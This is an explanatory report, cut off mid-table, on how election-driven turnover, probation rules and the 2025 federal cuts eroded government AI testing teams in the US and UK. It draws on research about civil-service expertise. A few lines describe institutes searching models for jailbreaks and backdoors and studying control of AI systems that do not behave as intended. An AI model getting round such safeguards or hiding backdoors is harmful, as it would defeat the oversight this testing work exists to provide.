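# Turnover of Government AI Staff and the Loss of Expertise Between Administrations

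## Government AI jobs and how people leave them

Since 2023, several governments have set up small teams of specialists who test advanced AI models and advise officials on them. These specialists may leave for companies that want the same skills, or lose their jobs when an election or a new leader brings in people with other priorities. Few people know how to test such models, so a government that loses its specialists may be unable to test them, at least for a while.

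Before the American company Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet model on 22 October 2024, it gave two government teams access. One was from the US institute, a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that has had three names since 2023, and the other was from its British counterpart. Both institutes were then called the AI Safety Institute (AISI). Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the tests. Staff asked the model questions with known answers. They also ran it as an agent, giving it software tools and a task and letting it work until it finished or ran out of steps. Scientists watched it closely, and machine-learning experts looked for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse.

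The UK institute used 47 hacking challenges, 32 of which were not public. The US institute tried connecting the model to bioinformatics tools, and with them the model sometimes outscored human experts on biology research questions. The teams gave Anthropic their findings before the release. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes their later testing of o1, which came out in December.

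By mid-February 2025 the US institute had lost its leader, and Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people. A new test method is easily lost when staff leave, because only the few people who built it know how to run it and when its results are unreliable.

### The bodies that employ AI experts

NIST, part of the US Commerce Department, sets out the US institute's present remit in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Under this remit, the institute is industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It signs voluntary testing agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. It also checks foreign systems for backdoors and covert influence.

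Other US government offices need AI experts for different work. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president on research and technology, and the Office of the National Cyber Director advises the president on cybersecurity. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office helps the armed forces adopt AI and data tools. The US Digital Service, which began in 2014, sent software engineers into agencies to repair failing websites and systems. In January 2025 President Trump turned it into the US DOGE Service, a base for his cost-cutting drive.

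In August 2026 the National Security Agency, which gathers intelligence from foreign communications, was also taking a key role in the government's voluntary model-testing programme, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The force has four leaders and no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so a later president could drop it without asking Congress.

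The UK's AI Security Institute, which has used that name since February 2025, is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It says it has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. It tests leading models before and after release, studies safeguards and ways to control AI systems that do not behave as intended, and funds outside research on the same problems.

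### Which jobs end with an administration

An American president brings in a large layer of officials from outside the civil service. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024) counts about 3,700 political appointees among the more than 7,000 people who lead the federal bureaucracy. Lewis (2024), in *The Number of Political Appointees*, puts the figure at approximately 4,000:

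- about 1,340 whom the Senate must confirm;
- 500 to 600 whom the president appoints without the Senate;
- 700 to 800 in the Senior Executive Service, the top management grade, where career officials hold most of the posts;
- 1,200 to 1,500 in Schedule C, a category for lower-ranking political staff.

Most political appointees serve at the president's pleasure and leave office when the president does, but some stay on. Barack Obama kept George W. Bush's defence secretary, Robert Gates, until 2011. Congress has also given certain posts, mainly on regulatory boards, fixed terms that can outlast a presidency.

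Far fewer posts change hands in Britain. Apart from ministers, the political appointees there are special advisers. The Cabinet Office's *Annual Report on Special Advisers 2026* (2026) lists 159 of them at the end of March 2026, or 0.03 per cent of the civil service. That number is a record, up from 129 in March 2024, a few months before the last change of governing party (Dunton, 2026, *Spad numbers rocket to all-time high under Starmer*). A special adviser's job ends automatically when the appointing minister leaves office, or straight after a general election if that comes sooner. The science secretary, whose department houses the UK institute, had five special advisers.

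The United States has about 25 times as many political appointees as Britain has special advisers, and the ratio understates the difference because American appointees run agencies. The Institute for Government's *Special advisers* explains that special advisers may not manage public funds or the civil service. The permanent officials who do so normally stay when the government changes. Britain is also more typical than the United States, since Lewis gives a range of a few dozen to a few hundred appointees for other developed democracies.

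Even in the United States, few of the people who test models are likely to be political appointees. Lewis finds that presidents place fewer of them in scientific and technical agencies, where a bad appointment is more likely to cause a visible failure. A tester is more likely to hold a job of one of these kinds:

- **Career post in the competitive service.** The agency hires on merit through the standard process and expects the person to serve successive administrations. For the first three years the appointment is "career-conditional", which means a weaker position in layoffs.
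- **Excepted service.** The agency hires outside the standard process, often to get a specialist quickly, and the job often carries weaker protection. Schedule C belongs to the excepted service, but so do many jobs with no political role.
- **Fixed-term post.** The appointment has an end date from the start.
- **Detail.** Another employer lends the person. Federal agencies lend staff to one another, and under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act universities, state governments and some non-profit organisations can lend theirs.

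A newer category, Schedule Policy/Career, strips dismissal protections from career posts that the government says influence policy.

| Kind of job | How it can end | Effect of a new president |
|---|---|---|
| Political appointee | Resignation; removal at will; expiry of a fixed term, for the few who have one | Normally ends |
| Career, competitive service | Resignation or retirement; dismissal, with formal protections after probation; reduction in force | None by itself |
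| Excepted service (non-political) | The same routes, with a longer trial period for most and often fewer protections | None by itself |
| Fixed-term post | Expiry without renewal; resignation, dismissal or reduction in force before then | None by itself, but new managers decide on renewal |
| Detail | Expiry or early end of the loan; the person goes back to the home employer | None by itself, but new managers can end the loan |

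### Probation

An agency can dismiss a civil servant with few formalities during probation. *Strengthening Probationary Periods in the Federal Service* (Executive Order 14284, Federal Register, April 2025) sets the period at one year in the competitive service. In the excepted service, the equivalent "trial period" lasts two years, or one for veterans and others with hiring preference. First-time supervisors also serve a probationary period, so a promotion can put a long-serving official back on probation.

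The order reversed the default at the end of probation. Previously, probationers automatically became permanent employees. Since late July 2025, the job has ended on the last day of probation unless the agency certifies, within the preceding 30 days, that keeping the person "advances the public interest". The employee has to make that case, and the agency head may weigh the agency's needs and goals as well as the person's performance. The stated reason is that agencies had let too many poor performers through. That complaint is fair, since agencies did not have to justify keeping anyone, but the new test also allows an agency to drop a good tester because testing has gone out of favour.

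NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System (APMS)* (2012) allows up to three years of probation for scientists and engineers in both the competitive and the excepted service, on the grounds that research results are often hard to judge after one. Two federal court decisions had made the long probation difficult to use, so in 2012 NIST waived, for these staff, legal clauses that protect civil servants after a year's service. It also waived probationers' right of appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, the body that has traditionally heard civil servants' cases.

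It is unclear whether NIST's three-year period survived the 2025 order. The order does not apply where a statute provides otherwise, and NIST's power to depart from the usual rules dates to a 1986 act of Congress. But the three-year period itself comes from NIST's personnel plan, the order replaced some of the regulations that NIST had waived, and it makes no exception for NIST by name.

A new body has few staff who have finished probation. GZERO Media's *Trump plans firings at NIST, tasked with overseeing AI* noted in February 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute dated only from 2023, so an across-the-board cut of probationary staff could hit it especially hard. If NIST applied the full three-year probation, no scientist it had recruited to the institute from outside government could have finished by then. Under the 2025 order, a recruit's earlier federal service counts towards probation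 only if it was in the same agency and the same line of work, with no break longer than 30 days.

Employees dismissed during a probationary or trial period on or after 2 September 2026 appeal to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency. OPM's *Streamlining Probationary and Trial Period Appeals* limits the grounds to discrimination based on party politics or marital status, and faulty procedure in dismissals based on events before the appointment. In the excepted service, only people on a particular kind of veterans' appointment can appeal. An AI specialist on an ordinary trial period who thinks the agency misjudged their work cannot appeal under this rule, though they can still bring claims such as racial discrimination elsewhere.

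### Resignation, dismissal and reduction in force

Employees who resign choose to leave, though they may be under pressure to do so. A deferred resignation takes effect at a later date. In January 2025 the Trump administration offered this option to most federal civilian staff, who could agree to leave and be paid until the end of September, in most cases without working. In a dismissal, an agency ends one person's employment, whether for poor work, for misconduct or during probation. In a reduction in force, the agency abolishes posts and ranks staff to determine who leaves.

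The labels used to record why staff leave can mislead. A tester who expects to be dismissed and takes deferred resignation is counted as leaving voluntarily, and a fixed-term expert whose contract runs out may not be counted as a loss.

A fixed-term contract does not protect an employee from a reduction in force. The Department of Commerce's handbook (2025) applies to term appointees as well as permanent staff, and to people under NIST's own personnel system. In July 2026, OPM moved to put recent performance reviews ahead of length of service when ranking employees for layoffs, according to Government Executive's *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals* (2026). That could help a young testing team, whose members would rank near the bottom of any list based on seniority.

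The accompanying rules are less favorable to them. Appeals against a reduction in force move from the Merit Systems Protection Board to OPM, and employees can no longer challenge the final decision in federal court. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, argued that the board's backlog stretched to months and sometimes years, and that separate OPM staff would handle appeals. Raymond Limon, a former board member, replied that employees would lose the chance to cross-examine witnesses before an independent judge and would be left with a "paper exercise". A faster decision helps a person without a salary, but Limon's argument is stronger for an expert who suspects a political motive, because a director appointed by the president now has final authority over the appeal. Kupor is also one of the four officials Trump chose to lead the Super Intelligence Force.

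### Losing people, leaders, mission or independence

News of trouble at a testing body may mean that staff have left, a leader has left, the mission has changed, or the body has lost its independence. Any of these can happen without the others, and they need different remedies. A hiring drive can replace testers, but it doesn't help a team that isn't allowed to publish its findings.

In February 2025, when up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees were apparently about to lose their jobs, Fortune (2025) judged the US institute "effectively done for". In early March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, 42 of them in the offices that handle semiconductor subsidies, and Axios (2025) reported that no technical staff were among those dismissed. The dismissals are therefore no evidence that NIST fired its model testers, but some testers may have resigned, which a count of dismissals would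 not show.

Chris Fall resigned as the institute's director in July 2026 after about three months. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the institute as lacking permanent leadership at a delicate moment. A vacancy at the top can delay decisions without any loss of technical staff or their knowledge.

A change of mission can also leave the whole staff in place. Stanciuc describes the institute's first renaming as part of a shift in emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation. Its current remit includes resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which is work more for trade diplomats than for testers. But the institute continued to evaluate models, and in 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June.

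Independence concerns who directs the work and who may see the results. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the institute's staff were answering to the White House and that it had stopped publishing its research. About two weeks later, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced that the institute was seeking public comments on draft guidance for running tests. "SI" stands for super intelligence, and "uplift" means the extra ability that a system gives its user. The institute was therefore still releasing some material, but guidance on running tests does not replace test results.

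## What turnover does to government agencies

*A Government of Strangers* (Heclo, 1977) draws on participants' own words to describe how political appointees try to gain control of the Washington bureaucracy and how senior career officials try to keep its work going. The strangers are the appointees, who come from outside to change policy. They need help from career officials who know the agency far better than they do and may like the policy as it is.

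Heclo concluded that career officials often sabotaged their political superiors, but Brookings' *Why Not the Best* notes that he gave no systematic evidence. This matters because the usual argument for putting more loyalists into agencies is that career staff will not otherwise do what an elected president wants.

### Moe's case for politicising agencies

In his 1985 essay "The Politicized Presidency", the political scientist Terry Moe argued that politicising agencies is a rational response to the president's position. A president politicises an agency by choosing its staff for loyalty or by placing more political appointees above its career officials.

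Lewis (2009) describes Moe's argument that the public holds the president responsible for the performance of the whole government. But presidents inherit most of its institutions and have few ways to rebuild them, so they draw decisions into the White House and bend the personnel rules to get their own people into the agencies. Moe doubted that career employees would follow a president's direction. He also thought that presidents, being politicians first, care less about effectiveness than about having staff who respond to their political needs. He gave the example of the White House Office, where everyone serves at the president's pleasure, as suiting a president better than the Bureau of the Budget (later the Office of Management and Budget).

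Moe's account of the motive is convincing, and a president elected on a promise to change policy has a fair claim to agencies that will carry it out. It is less clear that career staff obstruct such changes. *Implementing Schedule F*, from the Democracy Reform Primer Series, reviews research relevant to plans to make many career officials dismissible at will. It concludes that officials do use their own judgement, but that this does not clearly put presidents at a systematic disadvantage. It also links merit-based civil services with better performance and less corruption.

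### Why officials acquire expertise

*Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) assumes that officials have to acquire much of their expertise on the job, and that this takes effort. The traditional defence of the civil service rests instead on "neutral competence", the idea that apolitical experts will give honest advice and then carry out whatever elected leaders decide. On that view, the experts already exist, and government only has to find them and keep politics out of their way.

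Some of what an official learns, such as the agency's records system or the fine points of its policy process, is worth much less to any other employer. An official who spends years mastering it may lose her post, or her superiors may use her knowledge for policies she dislikes, and her effort is then wasted. If she foresees this, she may not learn it in the first place. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

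Gailmard and Patty built a mathematical model of the problem with a legislature, an official, and two periods. In each period, the result of a policy depends partly on circumstances that only an expert can observe and correct for. Officials are either "zealots," who care about the policy, or "slackers," who care only about pay. The legislature cannot tell them apart or pay a bonus for expertise, but it can decide how much discretion to give an official, meaning how far she may depart from its default policy.

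The game then runs as follows:

1. The legislature sets the official's discretion for the first period.
2. The official decides whether to pay the cost of becoming an expert, and then makes policy.
3. She decides whether to stay or to take a better-paid job outside. If she wants to stay, she can do so only with a certain probability, which stands for the security of her job.
4. If she stays, the legislature sets her discretion again, this time knowing whether she became an expert. If she goes, a new official takes the post.

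Slackers never become experts, because expertise earns them nothing, and they all leave for the better pay. A zealot who does become an expert gets more discretion in the second period, since the legislature gains from letting an informed person decide. That extra influence is her reward. Gailmard and Patty's condition for her to invest, with its terms regrouped, is

$$A + p\,(B - G) \ge C$$

Here *A* is the value to her of making policy with full knowledge in the first period. *B* is the value to her of making policy herself in the second period, as an expert with wide discretion, rather than leaving it to a successor. *G* is the pay she gives up by staying, *p* is the probability that she can keep her job, and *C* is the cost of learning. Gailmard and Patty assume that *A* alone is smaller than *C*, so nobody learns the job for just one period.

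Suppose that, on a common scale, *A* is 4, *B* is 20, *G* is 6 and *C* is 12. If the official has a 90 per cent chance of keeping her job, she gains 4 + 0.9 × 14 = 16.6 from learning. This is more than *C*, so she learns. If the chance falls to 50 per cent, she gains only 4 + 0.5 × 14 = 11, which is less than *C*, so she doesn't learn. She breaks even when the chance is about 57 per cent.

A secure job alone is not enough to make her learn. If the chance stays at 90 per cent but her superiors shut her out of decisions, so that *B* falls from 20 to 14, she gains 11.2 and again doesn't learn. Doubling the pay gap from 6 to 12 has the same effect. In both cases *B* is still larger than *G*, so she would have stayed if she had already been an expert. A count of resignations would miss this kind of damage, in which officials never acquire the expertise.

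The model therefore has two possible outcomes. In one, which Gailmard and Patty call a "regime of clerkship", nobody becomes an expert, the legislature grants no discretion, and staff come and go. In the other, "politicized competence", the zealots become experts and make careers in government. The model has no outcome in which indifferent people become experts and neutrally carry out the legislature's wishes.

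This is awkward for both sides of the older debate. Defenders of the civil service have to give up the idea of the neutral expert. Moe's president loses expertise by gaining control, because making officials easier to dismiss lowers *p* and cutting them out of decisions lowers *B*. But even in the model, secure jobs are not always best for the legislature. The legislature does better with clerks when a policy needs little expert judgement or when officials want something very different from what it wants. Gailmard and Patty also accept that secure tenure takes away one of the ways managers can motivate people.

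One counterintuitive result is that the more zealots there are among potential recruits, the less reason each has to learn the job or stay in it, because she can leave for the outside salary and trust her successor to do the work well.

These conclusions are all deduced from assumptions, and the most important one for technical staff is that expertise loses at least some of its value outside government. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) modelled the same sorting of slackers from zealots, with wages and promotion standards as the tools, and found that an agency needs quite different personnel policies depending on whether the private sector values what its staff learn.

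### Who leaves after an election

If new presidents made government work much less attractive to career officials, departures should jump when one takes office. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) tests this with the personnel records of 3.5 million civilian employees outside the defence departments from 1988 to 2011. It excludes political appointees and estimates each person's chance of leaving in a given year, controlling for age, occupation, agency, length of service and local unemployment.

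The jump in departures occurs only near the top. Among career members of the Senior Executive Service, a corps of about 7,000 top managers, the chance of leaving rises from about 7.7 per cent in an ordinary year to 9.3 per cent in a new president's first year, which means roughly 110 extra departures. Supervisors lower down are only slightly more likely to leave. Staff in the upper grades just below the executive level are slightly less likely to leave, perhaps because departures above them open up promotions.

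Disagreement over policy adds to the effect. Bolton and colleagues used experts' ratings to classify agencies as liberal, moderate or conservative. They counted an agency as mismatched if it was liberal under a Republican president or conservative under a Democrat. By the third year of a presidency, senior executives in mismatched agencies were 1.7 percentage points more likely to leave than those in other agencies. The difference faded after that, and it reversed in second terms.

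The political factors add up over time. A senior executive in a well-matched agency that is high on the president's agenda has a 19.75 per cent chance of leaving within three years if no new president arrives in that time. The chance is 25.85 per cent if a new president arrives and the agency is poorly matched and low on the agenda. Bolton and colleagues call these effects neither negligible nor overwhelming, which seems right. The timing adds to the harm, because the extra departures come when the political posts above are also empty or held by newcomers. The Trump administration, for instance, was relying on sanctions against North Korea and Iran just as the State Department's leading sanctions experts were leaving.

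Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, reached a similar conclusion about the lower ranks by a different method. They matched federal personnel records for 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations to identify the party affiliation of nearly two million people. Political appointees were 49 percentage points more likely to be Democrats under a Democratic president than under a Republican one. Among civil servants, the difference was close to zero. Civil servants of the president's party did not earn noticeably more, and those of the other party were no more likely to be transferred out of Washington.

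Presidents have tried to change this. Spenkuch and colleagues cite a Nixon White House personnel manual that told appointees to get a career executive to leave by calling him in and telling him, without witnesses, that he was no longer wanted. They also found that new hires to the career executive ranks were 6 to 10 per cent more likely to belong to the president's party. But most civil servants stayed in their jobs, so at any time many officials were working for a president they had probably voted against.

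### What happens to the work

Staff who stay may still work less well. Spenkuch and colleagues tested this on procurement officers, who buy goods and services for the government and whose results are unusually easy to measure. They linked about 1.08 million contracts to 15,187 officers and compared each officer's contracts under a president of the officer's own party with those under a president of the other party. Comparing officers with themselves prevents the results from being skewed by any difference in the kinds of contracts Democrats and Republicans handle.

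Under a president of the other party, cost overruns were higher by about 1 per cent of the contract's initial value, or roughly 6 per cent of the average overrun. The effect was concentrated in large, uncertain contracts, where more depends on the officer's effort. Complex contracts were also more likely to run late. The effect on overruns appeared around both the Bush-Obama and Obama-Trump transitions, so it wasn't a reaction to one unusual president.

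The officers had similar workloads and similar kinds of contract under both parties, so a change of duties does not explain the result. Spenkuch and colleagues think the cause is morale. In a large repeated survey, federal staff reported putting in more effort and feeling more attached to their organisation's mission when their own party held the White House, although this evidence is less direct than the evidence on costs.

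The harm here comes from staff who stay in their jobs when the mission changes from one they preferred. It is a drawback of the protection that keeps them there. A defender of Moe could fairly cite this result, since officers who shared the president's politics would have wasted less money. But replacing the officers with political allies would do harm of its own, which the study does not measure.

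Brazil shows what can happen when politicians do control staffing. Mayors there choose many school headmasters and can hire some teachers on contracts without job security. In *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (2018, published in a journal in 2022), Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco studied the local elections of 2008 and 2012. They compared towns where the ruling party had narrowly lost with towns where it had narrowly won, since the outcome of such close races is close to chance. Comparing all towns would be misleading, because voters may throw out a party whose schools are already getting worse. The full sample held 2,500 municipalities in the first election and 3,114 in the second, and the estimates come from the close races among them.

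One year after the election, a change in the mayor's party had raised the share of schools with a new headmaster by 28 percentage points and the share of new teachers by 11 points. Test scores were 0.08 standard deviations lower in fourth grade and 0.05 lower in eighth grade. (A standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores spread around the average.) Some of the most successful known reforms, such as smaller classes, raise scores by only 0.17 to 0.28 standard deviations, so the change of party lowered scores by about a third as much as a very good reform raises them.

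Several checks support the view that staff upheaval caused the fall in scores. In the same towns, neither staffing nor scores changed in schools that the mayor did not control. Municipal spending on education did not fall, and it made no difference whether the winning party was on the left or the right. The new headmasters had less experience and the new teachers less education, but these differences account for only part of the fall in scores. Staff in the affected schools also reported less training, fewer pupil programmes and less collaboration. The study cannot show how much of the harm came from losing particular people and how much from disrupted routines, because both happened at once.

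### Contrary findings and the benefits of new people

Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, repeated the Brazilian analysis and got essentially the same results. He then applied the same method to Chile, found no effect on test scores, and concluded that the evidence from the two countries together points to a weak negative effect. Akhtari and colleagues had tied the harm to systems in which politicians control staffing. Chile would fit that explanation if its new mayors replaced fewer teachers and headmasters than Brazil's, but the test scores alone cannot show whether they did.

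Toral (2024), in *Turnover*, argues that governments that have lost an election also reshuffle staff and disrupt services before they hand over power. Anyone who measures the damage from the day the winners take office may therefore start too late and blame them for some disruption that the outgoing government caused.

Others think a regular supply of outsiders improves government. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued in a paper addressed to President Bush that the American mixture of career executives and "in-and-out" appointees, who spend a few years in government and then return to other work, is more effective than the alternatives. It advised him to resist calls for fewer appointees and to choose people with substantial and varied experience. The paper relies on historical analysis, surveys and interviews with executives, which are weaker evidence for a causal claim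 than the Brazilian elections. Its conclusion is compatible with the Brazilian findings because it concerns leaders above a career staff who remain, while the Brazilian mayors replaced the people who ran and taught in schools.

Turnover below senior levels can also help an organisation that attracts better staff. Duchini, Lavy and colleagues (2025), in *Personnel policy in public sector organizations*, studied English academies, which are state-funded schools that an outside sponsor has taken over. The sponsors dropped pay scales based on seniority, so teachers with equal experience could earn quite different amounts. Duchini and colleagues conclude that a high-performance culture led less motivated staff to leave and high achievers to join, even where the school could not fire anyone. But the sponsors could pay good teachers more, which a government department with fixed pay grades often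 cannot do.

Turnover can help or harm an agency, depending on who leaves and who replaces them. Brazilian schools lost many staff at once because of an election result, and their replacements were less qualified. In the English academies, the less motivated staff left.

### Applying the research to a small technical team

None of these studies covers a team like the US institute or its British counterpart, and some of their findings apply poorly to such teams. The clearest example is their finding that few junior officials choose to leave after an election. Bolton and colleagues' data end in 2011 and those of Spenkuch and colleagues in 2019, so neither study includes the dismissals and deferred resignations of 2025. The finding is therefore no basis for predicting what happens when the government sets out to reduce its staff.

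These findings are also hard to apply to small AI teams. Bolton and colleagues found that departures among senior executives rose by 1.6 percentage points, which would be about half a person in a team of 30. Such an average is useful for planning a civil service of millions, but in a small team, who leaves matters more than how many. Much of the stability in these studies also comes from long-serving officials with strong job protection, and a new team has few of them.

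Gailmard and Patty's reasoning applies better, with one large change. Their officials learn things that are worth less elsewhere, but an AI tester learns skills that frontier developers will pay for. If becoming an expert in the numerical example also adds 10 to what the official could earn outside, learning is worth at least 4 + 10 = 14 to her even if she intends to leave, so she learns the job however insecure it is. But as an expert she now gives up 16 by staying, instead of 6. If her superiors then shut her out of decisions and *B* falls from 20 to 14, she leaves.

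When skills are portable, the main danger is therefore that the government trains people and then loses them. Influence and pay do more to prevent this than job security does. For a tester, influence might mean that senior officials read her results, or that a developer fixes a flaw she has found before releasing a model. She can lose that influence if the mission changes. If learning raised outside pay by more than 12, even slackers would train at public expense and then leave, but Gailmard and Patty's assumptions rule this case out.

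A tester also learns how her own team's tests behave, which officials will act on a warning and what each developer has agreed to share. A company would pay little for most of this knowledge, so staff who expect to be gone in a year have little reason to master it or write it down for others.

The procurement findings probably apply to model testing broadly, but not in detail. The effect was strongest in complicated work that depends on individual effort, and model testing is work of that kind. But party registration is a poor guide to whether a tester agrees with the institute's mission. Someone who joined to study catastrophic risks could lose motivation when the emphasis moves to trade and standards, regardless of party. Testing also lacks a measure equivalent to cost overruns, because a half-hearted evaluation that misses a dangerous capability looks much the same as a careful one that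 correctly finds nothing.

Politicians can replace many of the staff in Brazil's schools, as they can in a young AI testing team. Model testers would probably take longer to replace than teachers, whom a mayor can usually find. But AI changes much faster than primary education, and a recruit straight from a frontier developer may know more about current models than a colleague with three years in government. A testing team therefore needs some turnover. It can absorb new people if they arrive a few at a time and work for some months beside those who already run the tests, which is impossible if a new administration dismisses the team in its first spring.

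## The hiring of AI specialists in 2023–2024 and the cuts of 2025

The Biden administration ran its recruiting drive for AI specialists in its last fifteen months. When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, many of the recruits were still on probation and others held temporary jobs, so they were among the easiest federal employees to remove.

### How the AI talent surge worked

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI. The order launched the AI talent surge, a drive to hire AI specialists across the government, and set up a task force to speed up the hiring. White House officials convened the task force, whose members included the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles buildings, purchasing and technology for other agencies.

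The AI and Tech Talent Task Force opened a single website for applicants and supported job fairs, where some agencies made tentative offers on the spot. According to its report *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), the government's technology fellowships and similar programmes received nearly four times as many AI applications in the month after the order as in earlier periods.

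OPM gave agencies two quicker ways to hire. Direct-hire authority let them appoint qualified people without rating and ranking every applicant. It covered computer scientists, data scientists, IT specialists and a few related occupations, and agencies used it in about 30 per cent of their AI job announcements. OPM also authorised temporary excepted-service appointments of up to four years for urgent AI work, and let agencies adjust the usual qualifications. People hired in these ways were on probation or fixed terms, so they had little job security.

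The task force conceded that the government still could not match private salaries for technical roles. OPM issued guidance on incentive pay and remote work, and asked Congress to raise the limits on special salary rates.

Some recruits came through two existing GSA programmes. The Presidential Innovation Fellows brought in senior technologists as advisers for a year. The US Digital Corps hired people early in their careers for two years and then moved them into permanent jobs. The Department of Homeland Security started its own AI Corps and planned to fill 50 posts through direct hiring.

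### Counting the recruits

By 31 March 2024 the government had made more than 172 hires. Agencies had recruited more than 150 of them directly, the source of the often-quoted figure of 150. Another 21 were Presidential Innovation Fellows and one had joined the US Digital Service. In July the White House put the total at more than 200, according to Federal News Network's *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far*. On 30 October The White House (2024) reported more than 250, with over 30 in the AI Corps, and OPM (2024) repeated the total in November.

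The task force's April plan was to hire more than 500 people in addition to those who would join by August, and Government Executive (2024) also reported the 500 as additional. Federal News Network, however, described the July figure as nearly halfway to a goal of 500. If the 500 were additional, the target was about 750 hires by September 2025, and the government had made about a third of them when Biden's term was nearly over.

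Agencies reported their own counts of "AI and AI-enabling" roles, which included lawyers, sociologists, product managers and recruiters as well as people who build and test models. The task force broke its count down by hiring route, not by agency, so it doesn't show how many people joined the US institute.

The administration carried out its plan on time. In September 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined 13 of the order's requirements on AI management and staffing. Its report, *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024), found that agencies had fully implemented all of them. This is evidence of good administration, but not of how well the recruits did their jobs.

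### What the recruits did

Much of the work involved using AI in public services. Recruits looked for ways to cut waiting times at Social Security, simplify tax filing and help veterans track their medical care, according to Bennett's April 2025 TIME article, *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*. Others wrote policy on the government's own use of AI, or advised on making the electricity grid more resilient and issuing permits faster. The US Digital Service helped Homeland Security set up three trials of generative AI.

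New staff did not always have the resources they needed. The task force surveyed 161 federal employees at 36 agencies, and about half said they lacked the data, software or computing power to build, test or audit AI. The survey was small, but it suggests that hiring alone would not have given agencies the capacity they wanted.

### Revocation and the hiring freeze

Trump revoked Biden's order soon after taking office, though Brookings notes that Trump's budget office kept many of the structures Biden had created or expanded for managing AI in agencies. Revoking the order did not dismiss anyone, but it removed the stated purpose of the temporary jobs that OPM had authorised for carrying it out, which probably made those jobs harder to defend.

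The administration also froze most civilian hiring in January 2025, with exemptions for fields such as immigration enforcement, national security and public safety. The freeze was still in force in June 2026, with no end date. According to the Pew Research Center (2026), departures from the federal workforce rose from 192,562 in 2024 to 348,219 in 2025, an increase of about 156,000. New hires fell from 263,433 to 116,912, a drop of about 147,000. The fall in hiring therefore shrank the workforce nearly as much as the rise in departures did.

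A hiring freeze can seriously damage a young technical team even if no one is dismissed. Specialists with valuable skills leave every year, and during a freeze their managers may be unable to replace them.

### Dismissals during probation

In early 2025 the administration told agencies to identify probationary employees they did not want to keep. Dismissals of probationary employees received a great deal of attention but were a small share of all departures. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) covers 22 large agencies from January 2025 to early January 2026 and counts 6,697 dismissals during a probationary or trial period. That is less than 2 per cent of the roughly 378,000 people who left those agencies.

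However, the dismissals fell heavily on recent recruits, and AI specialists were unusually likely to be among them. About a quarter of federal job listings that asked for AI skills dated from 2024 or later, according to Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026), so many people hired through them were still on probation in February 2025. Former officials told Bennett that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, fired hundreds of recent technology hires as part of its wider removal of probationary and fixed-term staff.

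Two federal district courts, in Maryland and California, then ordered about 20 agencies to reinstate dismissed probationary employees. Higher courts suspended both orders. In September 2025 an appeals court held that the states that brought the Maryland case had no standing to sue, and the case ended. The California court ruled the same month that OPM had no authority to direct other agencies to fire their probationary employees. The government appealed, and the appeal was still pending in June 2026.

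*Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the ruling did not require agencies to reinstate many of the people they had fired. Some employees were fired and reinstated several times. Others were put on leave as soon as they were reinstated, which left them on the payroll but not working, and a few did not start work again until December 2025.

### Deferred resignation

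Far more people left by agreeing to resign. On 28 January 2025, OPM emailed federal employees an offer of deferred resignation and warned that "we cannot give you full assurance regarding the certainty of your position". An earlier edition of GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), published in February, found that agencies had approved 143,904 people for this offer or similar ones of their own by the end of June 2025. Deferred resignations accounted for about 129,000 of the departures in GAO's full-year count, or roughly a third.

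OPM's director, Scott Kupor, described 92 per cent of departures in 2025 as voluntary, according to FedManager's *OPM Reports 317,000 Fed Departures in 2025, DoD Largest Drop in Number*. But in Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026), former employees said they had quit because their workplaces had become toxic or because they expected to be laid off if they refused the offer. Kupor's figure is therefore weak evidence that people wanted to leave.

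Formal layoffs were rare by comparison. GAO counts 6,331 people who lost their jobs through a reduction in force, nearly all at the departments of Education, State, and Health and Human Services.

### Offices that closed or changed purpose

The US Digital Service had more than 200 experts and support staff in early 2024. Some of its technologists lost their jobs when it became the base for DOGE. In late February 2025 another 21 resigned together over the office's new mission, saying they would not use their skills to dismantle public services.

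GSA closed 18F, its in-house team of software specialists, in early March 2025. The team had helped agencies build online services, including Direct File, a free system for filing tax returns. Brookings argues that cuts of this kind also removed people who had spent years persuading cautious agencies to try new technology. A replacement with the same programming skills would still have to earn those agencies' trust.

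GAO's figures give the overall change at the departments where AI specialists worked:

| Agency | AI-related work | Staff, December 2024 | Staff, January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
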